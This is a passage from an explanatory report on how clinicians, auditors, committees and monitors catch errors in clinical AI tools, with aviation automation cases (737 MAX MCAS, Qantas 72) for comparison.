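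The researchers analysed 1,034 decisions that the doctors made with the tool's help. In 165 of them, or 16 per cent, the doctor was wrong although the tool was right. Nearly all of these doctors had started with a wrong answer and kept it. By comparison, there were only 20 decisions in which a doctor gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice. The tool was right about 85 per cent of the time, so the doctors had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The picture is clearer when the two situations are separate:

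| When doctor and tool disagreed | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, tool right: doctor corrected the answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Doctor right at first, tool wrong: doctor kept the answer | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The experts were no better than the others at resisting wrong advice, and somewhat less willing to accept a correction. Overall, they ended up wrong despite correct advice in 16 per cent of decisions, about as often as the non-experts. Roser and colleagues instead emphasise that experts were more likely to abandon a right answer even though the tool agreed with it. This happened five times among the experts and six times among the far more numerous non-experts. The study included only four experts, so these comparisons are weak evidence about experts in general.

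When the researchers asked doctors why they had disregarded the tool, many could say only that its answer "did not feel right". The way the tool displayed its findings may have influenced them. In 82 per cent of the cases in which doctors corrected a mistake, its highlighting had stayed steady on the screen instead of flickering.

Doctors may also fail to use good advice in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but its investigators suggested that some had dismissed correct advice that conflicted with their first impression, and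 that others had asked the model poor questions.

A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem just by urging its doctors to be more sceptical. They would reject more correct advice along with more wrong advice, unless they also became better at telling the two apart.

### Errors in written notes

Doctors are better placed to catch errors when the AI system's output is a statement of fact about a patient they have just seen. Many now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

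Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, collected 467 comments that doctors in a large US hospital system had typed into an AI scribe about particular notes. The comments came from 50,123 visits. The researchers set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety and sorted the rest by subject. The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for gradually reducing a dose. Other doctors reported diagnoses the patient did not have, or notes that confused the patient's history with that of a relative in the room. Many complained that the program had left out parts of a discussion, such as the risks of an operation.

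Some errors are hard to miss. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking heart specialists describe an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. It also turned the blood-pressure drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Another draft advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy after the patient talked about a history of cancer.

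More plausible errors take some checking to catch. Physicians who gave feedback for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found a summary that described a patient's moderately narrowed heart valve as "severe", which could lead another doctor to consider the wrong treatment. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, an AI-written summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. A clinician checked the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug well. The blood test that might have shown the disease worsening had not yet been done.

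These examples show that doctors can catch such errors, but not how many they catch. Only 55 of the 470 doctors in Dai and colleagues' study left any written comments, and one of them left 151. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from one specialist. Doctors who overlook a mistake leave no report, and neither do those who quietly fix it, so nobody else learns whether the scribe is making the same mistake across the hospital. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, conclude that published research does not show whether clinicians catch the errors in AI-generated notes, or even whether they review the notes.

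### Why facts are easier to check

A doctor who has just prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug and reads 50 in the AI system's draft can check the prescription, which is independent of the system and gives a definite answer in seconds. The people who judged heart sounds had no independent record to check. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, but this gave them no new evidence, and they had to weigh their own hearing against a tool with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent.

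Sánchez hypothesises that the effort needed to check an AI's output explains much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful uses of AI in diagnosis. During a colonoscopy, for example, a tool can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at that spot. In one randomised trial, such a tool increased the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40 to 55 per cent. But checking a suggested diagnosis in a complicated case takes nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. None of the studies in the review tested the hypothesis directly.

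The hypothesis would also explain why the breast-screening readers did badly on the cancers that their tool had missed. They could check a mark by looking at one place, but to check that the tool had missed nothing, they had to search the whole image as carefully as they would without it. The difficulty of a check therefore does not depend only on whether it involves a written fact or an image.

Some AI-written notes contain no false statements but give too much weight to a minor complaint, or present the findings in an order that implies a different line of reasoning from the doctor's. Raka and colleagues distinguish these problems from factual errors and argue that recognising them takes more clinical experience, because the reader has to know what matters in the case.

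Omissions are hard to catch for another reason, since the reader sees nothing on the page to question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites research in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The doctor who held the consultation has a better chance of noticing a missing symptom or warning, at least while the conversation is fresh. A colleague who reads the note a month later has nothing to compare it with, even if they know just as much medicine.

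## Who notices when clinical AI fails across many patients?

Some failures of a clinical AI system show up only when somebody counts its errors over hundreds of patients. Others are obvious to staff in one small clinic but hard to see in the hospital's totals.

### How many cases it takes

If the head-scan tool's error rate doubles from 4 to 8 per cent after the hospital buys new scanners, an emergency doctor who sees 100 of its results a month will meet about eight errors a month, on average, instead of four. But the monthly count varies by chance. Even at the old rate, seven or more errors would occur in about one month in nine or ten, so a doctor who complained each time would set off many needless investigations. Waiting for nine errors would reduce the false alarms to about one month in 50, but the doctor would then miss the higher error rate in about three months out of five.

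Unlike that doctor, real doctors don't recognise every error. One who recognises half of them will notice about four a month after the change, and nine or more in only one month in 50. A doctor who recognised every error would have noticed about four a month before the change.

An audit does much better. Suppose a data scientist and a radiologist check 500 of the tool's results against later scans and the patients' outcomes. At the old error rate of 4 per cent, they would expect 20 errors, with a standard deviation (the typical variation due to chance) of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. They find about 40, more than four standard deviations above the expected number, which would almost never happen by chance. If they had agreed to raise the alarm at 30 errors, their risk of a false alarm would be about the same as the doctor's, but they would detect the doubling about 96 per cent of the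 time.

The audit's advantage comes from the number of cases. Five doctors would have the same evidence after a month if each recognised every error in 100 cases and they wrote them all on one list. Without the list, each doctor would know only about the errors in their own cases, which would look like a slightly bad month.

Now suppose the error rate stays at 4 per cent, except that the tool is always wrong about patients who have a certain metal clip in the brain. The hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, and 20 of them have the clip. The tool's yearly errors rise from about 400 to about 419, or from 4.0 to 4.2 per cent, which is within normal yearly variation. An audit of 500 random cases would include only one of these patients on average. But the clinic that looks after them would see the tool fail all 20 times. It would have good reason for suspicion after the first three, since a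 tool with a 4 per cent error rate would get three patients in a row wrong only about once in 16,000 tries.

An auditor could find this fault by comparing patients with and without the clip. The auditor would need a reason to look and a record of who has a clip, and the clinic could supply both.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The model had at least two faults, and different people noticed each one.

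In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because it had suddenly begun producing spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had once pointed to a bacterial infection could now easily come from the virus. The hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by a co-author of the letter, used its authority to stop the whole system.

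The letter presents the case as one where clinicians saw that a model's predictions didn't match their own judgement, but it does not record who first reported the problem. Several groups could have done so. Across 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions. Nurses and doctors would have noticed the increase on the ward, and a data scientist could have seen it on a chart without knowing which alerts were correct.

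The other fault had probably been there from the start but took much longer to establish. Epic had reported AUC values of up to 0.83. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside test in which the model scored 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Later research suggested that even the model's successes were less useful than they looked. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to recognise clinicians' suspicions. This is plausible because, as Wong and colleagues note, the original version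 used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the patient's score goes up, so the score partly reflects what the doctor already suspects.

Failures across many patients are hard to see from the bedside. An alert that arrives after the doctor has started treatment looks correct, if late. When the model misses a case, no alert appears, and the doctor who makes the diagnosis has no particular reason to think about the model. The researchers could see the pattern because they had timestamps for thousands of scores, orders and diagnoses and could put them in sequence.

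Clinicians may still have known that the alerts were of little use. Mirugwe cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023, though this partly reflects their workload. Staff who ignore an alert in effect override it, but they leave no explanation that a committee could act on.

### Testing the new version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, while the old version ran without showing its scores to staff. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

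To compare the sites fairly, the researchers looked at the score at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because there was no blood count in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

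If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have missed far more than 40 per cent of its cases. No doctor at either hospital could have worked out the right setting from their own patients, and Epic's average would not have revealed that setting either, so each hospital has to measure this itself.

The last row shows a gap in coverage that the AUC does not reflect. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left these cases out. At Michigan, nearly a third of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before the model could give a reliable score. Emergency department staff would know how often blood counts come back late, and why.

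False alarms also remain a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the rest more accurate.

The test also depends on what frontline staff did. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody overlooked would count as not having sepsis, and a low score from the model would count as correct. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues think such prompting had little effect, since the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced and staff had already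 been receiving alerts from the old one.

A clinical AI model can stay in use after researchers find faults in it. By the end of 2024, researchers had published several tests showing problems with the original model, yet in August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

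An audit compares a tool's output with some measure of the right answer, so it will miss the problem if that measure is wrong. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex health needs.

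The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients because its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Black patients in the US had less access to care, and less was spent on them than on White patients who were just as sick. Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sick people's care generally costs more, and the data are easy to get.

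Someone who checked the algorithm's predictions against actual bills would have found little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The researchers found the bias by using medical records to compare how many chronic illnesses patients with the same score had. The Black patients were considerably sicker. If the algorithm had ranked equally sick people equally, the share of Black patients among those it automatically selected for the programme would have risen from about 18 to about 47 per cent.

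The algorithm referred some patients with lower scores to their own doctors, who could choose to enrol them, but this removed only a small part of the disparity. A doctor judging whether one patient needed help could not see that healthier White patients elsewhere were getting higher scores.

A data scientist who accepted cost as the ground truth would have had no reason to look further. Finding the problem took people who could question that choice and had data on thousands of patients. Obermeyer is a doctor and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist, so the team combined medical knowledge with experience of analysing large datasets. None of them had the job of overseeing the algorithm. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) lists this case and the Epic model among its examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which it is unclear who has to monitor and correct a clinical AI system.

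The error affected a very large group, unlike the 20 patients with the metal clip, so the difficulty was not a lack of cases. Smaller groups can have both problems. Mirugwe gives the example of a tool that is 92 per cent accurate overall but 74 per cent accurate in one subgroup. If that subgroup makes up a tenth of patients, the tool is 94 per cent accurate for everyone else, so removing the subgroup would raise overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

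### Dividing the search

Finlayson and colleagues propose a division of labour between an AI governance committee and frontline clinicians. The committee should include people who understand the AI system and people who know how staff will use it, which in practice means machine-learning specialists and domain experts. The letter lists 14 kinds of change that can cause dataset shift, grouped under technology, patients and settings, and behaviour. For most of them it gives each side something to look for. These are some examples:

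| Change | Governance committee | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or laboratory test | Check whether the model was built for this equipment | Report changes in how staff collect data |
| Update to the records software | Watch for statistical changes in the model's inputs and outputs | Report mixed-up fields and odd behaviour after the update |
| New group of patients | Measure accuracy for each group | Report patients unlike those the service normally sees |
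| New treatment | Track accuracy and whether predicted risks match actual rates | Report models that begin to overestimate or underestimate risk |
| Change in clinical practice | Ask departments about major changes | Report subtle changes that may matter to the model |
| Staff relying too much or too little on the tool | Train staff and monitor how they use the tool | Know what the tool is for and watch for their own biases |

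The committee mostly measures the effects of a change, while clinicians are often the first to know that something has changed. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter describes several cases where this matters. In one, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care became much less accurate when the data management software changed, because the new program recorded the same measurements slightly differently. In another, the marks that doctors draw on skin before surgery affected a tool for detecting melanoma. Its specificity, the share of harmless spots it correctly identified as harmless, varied by up to 40 per cent depending on the marker. A data scientist might see the resulting errors without knowing about the marks, which a dermatologist might draw every day unaware that they affect the tool.

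The supplement also cites a study in which, for up to 86 per cent of laboratory tests, the time when a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. A hospital that starts ordering a test routinely for everyone could therefore make a model less accurate, even though the patients and the laboratory have not changed. Clinicians would know about the new routine at once, but they would have no reason to report it unless somebody had told them that the model used the timing.

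The proposal is expert advice, which the letter does not test. It is most convincing where clinicians would report something they can observe directly, such as a new scanner, a changed form or an unusual group of patients. Clinicians would also have to notice when a model "systematically" overestimates or underestimates risk, or does so only in certain seasons. The arithmetic above suggests that a single clinician is poorly placed to do this and could easily confuse a run of bad luck with a real trend. Such a report is more useful to the committee as a reason to check the data than as proof that the model has changed.

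Finlayson and colleagues also say that a clinician who reports a concern should hear what the committee did about it.

A model can perform poorly from its first day in a new setting. Mirugwe describes a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that had caught 87 per cent of cases in earlier tests. In public health centres in northern India it caught 60 to 80 per cent, and its specificity fell as low as 14 per cent, partly because the centres' cameras took poorer images. Camera operators could have reported the poor images, but finding out how much they reduced the tool's accuracy took a test against known diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently at first in any new setting, so that the committee can compare its output with what happens to patients before staff begin to rely on it.

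### What incident reports leave out

Official incident reports may show who notices AI failures. In the US, manufacturers and hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Between 2015 and October 2021, the agency received at least 266 reports about 25 devices that used machine learning.

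Problems with data input accounted for 82 per cent of these events, and most of these problems were mechanical. In 203 of the 218 cases, the device captured no data, for example because a moving part had broken or the machine had stopped mid-scan. One model of mammography machine was involved in 184 of all 266 reports. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm producing a wrong or inaccurate result.

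Problems with how people used a device were much rarer, at 18 reports, but a larger share of them involved harm:

| Type of problem | Reports | Reports with harm to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

The risk of harm was therefore about four times as high for problems with use. In one case, somebody planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop screen moved the target area with an accidental click. A later review missed the mistake, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. Five other reports came from people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and its measurement may well have been correct. An engineer who tested only the device's accuracy could miss that danger.

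The fourfold figure does not mean that mistakes in using these devices are four times as dangerous as faults in them. With only 18 reports about use, a few cases more or less would change the figure considerably. People may also be more likely to report a mistake in use when somebody has been hurt, whereas a manufacturer has to report a broken part even if it only could have hurt someone.

The reports also can't show which group is best at finding faults. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266, hospitals and other facilities submitted 11, and 14 were voluntary. But the law requires manufacturers to report problems they learn about, and they may have learned about many through complaints from nurses or radiographers. The clearest evidence of people catching problems comes from 11 near misses, in which users stopped a potentially harmful error, such as an excessive dose of insulin or radiation,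 before it reached the patient.

A system for reporting incidents can easily miss a gradual decline in an AI's performance, because there is no single event to report. Cohen (2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging their safety and effectiveness.

Hospitals' own safety staff, too, are often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit organisation that investigates problems with medical technology, published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 per cent had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent did not know. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and records what people believed,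 so it doesn't measure how common AI errors are.

ECRI has since asked clinicians and hospitals to report suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught in time. Its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report together and tell the sender what they found. If a tool fails for one patient at each of 20 hospitals, no single hospital will see the pattern, but an organisation that receives all the reports might.

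### Monitoring by machine

Most hospitals that monitor their radiology AI do so by reviewing small numbers of past cases labelled by hand, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). Small reviews, like a single doctor's experience, cover too few cases to reliably reveal a rise in errors. If the error rate doubles from 4 to 8 per cent, a batch of 50 cases will contain about four errors instead of two.

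Fang and colleagues describe an automated monitor for AI tools that detect bleeding in the brain. The monitor runs five other AI models, each with a different design, on the same scan and reports how many agree with the main tool. If few agree, the radiologist knows to look more closely or ask for a second opinion. The method doesn't need access to the main tool's inner workings, which companies rarely provide.

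The researchers tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. When the main tool reported a bleed, the monitor's warnings consistently improved accuracy, by enough to outweigh the false alarms. When the tool reported no bleed, the result depended on how common bleeds were. Where they were rare, nearly all the "no bleed" answers were already right, and the false alarms often outweighed the few extra bleeds the monitor helped find.

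The monitor also tended to fail on cases that radiologists find hard, such as very faint bleeds and harmless features that resemble blood. Its performance varied with patients' sex, age and race, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data. If the models all learned from reports that omitted the same kind of bleed, they could all give the same wrong answer. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that an output is consistent with what they learned than that it is right.

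The average level of agreement over several weeks would be the most useful figure for systemic oversight. A sudden fall could alert a hospital to a change long before anyone had checked enough patients' outcomes to notice it. Somebody would still have to find the cause, since a new scanner might cause errors in the five monitoring models without affecting the main tool. Fang and colleagues want suppliers to share the work of monitoring, because hospitals are at different stages of adopting AI and face different obstacles. They suggest that a professional body such as the American College of Radiology could check that suppliers do this.

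*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends that whoever monitors an AI system track its accuracy, how often staff override it, how many unnecessary investigations it causes and how patients fare, with separate figures for different groups and types of equipment. It also says hospitals should be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version. Monitors often have little earlier evidence to compare these figures with. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for the AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by December 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

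### Getting observations from the ward to the committee

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch. The article's title goes further than this evidence, because a study may not mention an arrangement that exists, and 12 studies can't show what hospitals do in general.

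Published guidance has a similar gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating systems that support clinical decisions. Twenty-three made recommendations about involving health professionals, but none suggested involving them in monitoring a system after its release. A hospital could therefore follow any of these frameworks and still have no way for a nurse's observation to reach the people who can change the model.

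One way to create such a route is to collect the decisions clinicians already make. A former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, a national virtual care service, told Pulse+IT, a digital health news site, that feedback from clinicians' overrides had been one of the service's most valuable safeguards when it introduced AI to help decide how urgently people needed care. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a trust in Britain's National Health Service studied disagreements between clinicians and an AI fracture-detection tool while the tool was in use. The trust used what it learned to write a checklist for introducing other AI systems.

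Pooled overrides can reveal a decline even if doctors miss many errors. Suppose doctors correct only half of the head-scan tool's mistakes. In every 500 cases, they would make about 10 corrections before the error rate doubled and about 20 afterwards, a rise of more than three standard deviations. This wouldn't require labelling any scans, but a radiologist would have to check a sample of the overrides because doctors also reject correct results.

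The calculation only works if doctors keep correcting the same share of errors. If they come to rely on the tool and correct only a quarter of its mistakes, they will make about 10 corrections after the error rate doubles, and the record will look the same as before.

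## What do pilots catch in cockpit automation, and what do engineers catch?

Pilots can often bring a malfunctioning aircraft under control without knowing what has gone wrong. Design engineers can find the cause and remove it from every aircraft of the same type, but in the cases below they did so only after a crew had encountered the fault in flight. Investigators can compare the two groups closely because flight recorders preserve what the automation did and how the crew responded, often to the second.

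### A function that relied on one sensor

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong sensor reading. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like earlier 737s that their pilots would not need new simulator training.

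MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the measured angle passed a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could tilt it back with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

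The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, MCAS was using the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high.

### What engineers assumed about pilots

Boeing's engineers accepted a single sensor because they expected pilots to cope if it failed. They classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The limit for a major failure is once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in 10 million for a hazardous one.

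One sensor easily met the limit for a major failure. Boeing had recorded 25 activations of the stall warning in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours, mostly because of faults in these sensors. KNKT estimated one failure in a million hours from the young MAX fleet, though this figure rests on a single failure. Neither rate leaves any margin if the failure is hazardous. Under the lower classification, Boeing also didn't have to do two detailed analyses of how each component's failure affects the aircraft. KNKT believes these could have revealed the problem with relying on one sensor.

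The crews did not do what Boeing had assumed:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the two Lion Air flights with the faulty sensor |
|---|---|
| Pilots would respond within three seconds | Both crews pulled back on the control column within about three seconds |
| They would use the trim switches to remove the force on the column | They did so inconsistently, and on the second flight the force reached 103 pounds, above the legal design limit of 75 |
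| They would recognise a runaway stabiliser and switch off the electric trim | One crew did so after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, and the other never did |
| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | Two activations without correction were enough to tilt the stabiliser fully nose-down |

The assumption about reaction time was roughly right. The pilots reacted quickly to the falling nose but took much longer to work out why it was falling.

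*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, suggests a reason. The faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests left out these warnings. The engineers only made the stabiliser move as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew.

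The tests also became less relevant as the design changed. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but after test flights it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. KNKT found that the simulator tests had never covered the full 2.5 degrees. The NTSB reported that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change, but both inquiries found that Boeing had not simulated a faulty sensor.

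Test pilots are an imperfect substitute for airline pilots in such tests. KNKT points out that they are usually exceptionally skilled and know more about an aircraft's design, although they train to imitate an average crew. A pilot in a test of stabiliser failures also has some idea of what will go wrong.

### What regulators and airline pilots knew

Boeing told flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that MCAS would have more power at low speeds. It updated one technical description but not the safety assessment of the stabiliser. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. These specialists had the knowledge to question a design that depended on one sensor, but the safety assessment still described a less powerful version of MCAS.

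The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation regulators, found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. It found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees authorized to approve design changes on the FAA's behalf. According to Reuters, the panel also found that the documents sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty technical assumptions, its managers for a lack of transparency and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight, according to the committee's announcement of its final report (2020).

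Airline pilots knew the least about MCAS. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it and that pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Indonesian regulators heard about MCAS at a Boeing briefing in April 2017, but the manuals and training for MAX pilots did not mention it.

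The existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the right one, but MCAS did not look like a runaway stabiliser. A runaway stabiliser moves continuously, while MCAS stopped when pilots used the trim switches and then started again. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was operating. The noise of the stick shaker may also have kept the crew from hearing the trim wheel turn.

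A message on the pilots' displays should have warned them that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in the next update to the display software.

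### The flight the day before

On 28 October 2018, a different crew flew the Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. Mechanics in Denpasar had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor because of earlier faults, but the replacement was misaligned. The stick shaker ran from take-off until landing, about 96 minutes.

The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's, decided his own were wrong and handed over control. He then confirmed the error against a standby display. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, noticed that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain saw the stabiliser moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the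 flight.

This crew identified which component was misbehaving and tested the idea without knowing that MCAS existed. But they did not understand how the symptoms were connected, and this affected what the captain wrote in the maintenance log. He reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He left out the runaway stabiliser, the cutout switches and the stick shaker, which he took for a consequence of the airspeed problem. The position of the switches might have given mechanics a clue, but somebody had returned them to normal after landing.

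A mechanic in Jakarta cleaned part of the system that measures air pressure, ran a test and released the aircraft. The standard procedures for the two reported disagreements would not have revealed the fault even if the mechanic had completed them, because they required only a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors, not a check of their readings. KNKT believes that the missing warning message would have led mechanics to the fault. The crew would probably have recorded the message, and the procedure for it included a check of the readings.

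The captain gave a better clue in a separate electronic safety report, where he wrote that the trim system had been "running to the wrong direction". But he filed it outside office hours, and the safety department did not acknowledge it until about 8.30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the aircraft crashed. He also sent the information to the duty manager, a pilot, who considered it an ordinary technical problem.

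The next crew had even less information. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the earlier faults while they prepared for the flight. After take-off, this captain kept the aircraft level by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then gave control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

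After this accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, according to the NTSB's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary report. But the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder showed electric trim working again about half a minute before the crash, followed by another activation of MCAS. The added instructions had helped the pilots choose the right switches but did not remove the danger. Boeing later redesigned how MCAS uses the angle-of-attack sensors.

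### Faults that only engineers could explain

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

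The crew had been receiving warnings for about two minutes, most of them false. They could not know what was causing the dives, but they recognised that more might follow, diverted to the nearest suitable airfield and landed within an hour. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the crew's response as timely and appropriate.

It took engineers to explain the dives. The A330 had three units that measured its speed, angle of attack and other data, and one had begun sending brief, wildly wrong values. The flight-control computers compared the three units' angle-of-attack readings. If a reading they relied on suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single wrong value, but the computers could accept a second one as real if it came 1.2 seconds after the first.

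Airbus's engineers had missed this weakness in the early 1990s, despite peer reviews, a safety assessment and tests. It caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 35 years flies 28,000 hours in total, so pilots would encounter this problem about once in a thousand careers.

The same unit on the same aircraft had sent similar errors in September 2006, without causing a dive. It worked normally after every restart, so a mechanic who restarted it would have found nothing wrong. Investigators never established what had triggered the errors, but Airbus could still change its software to prevent them from causing another dive.

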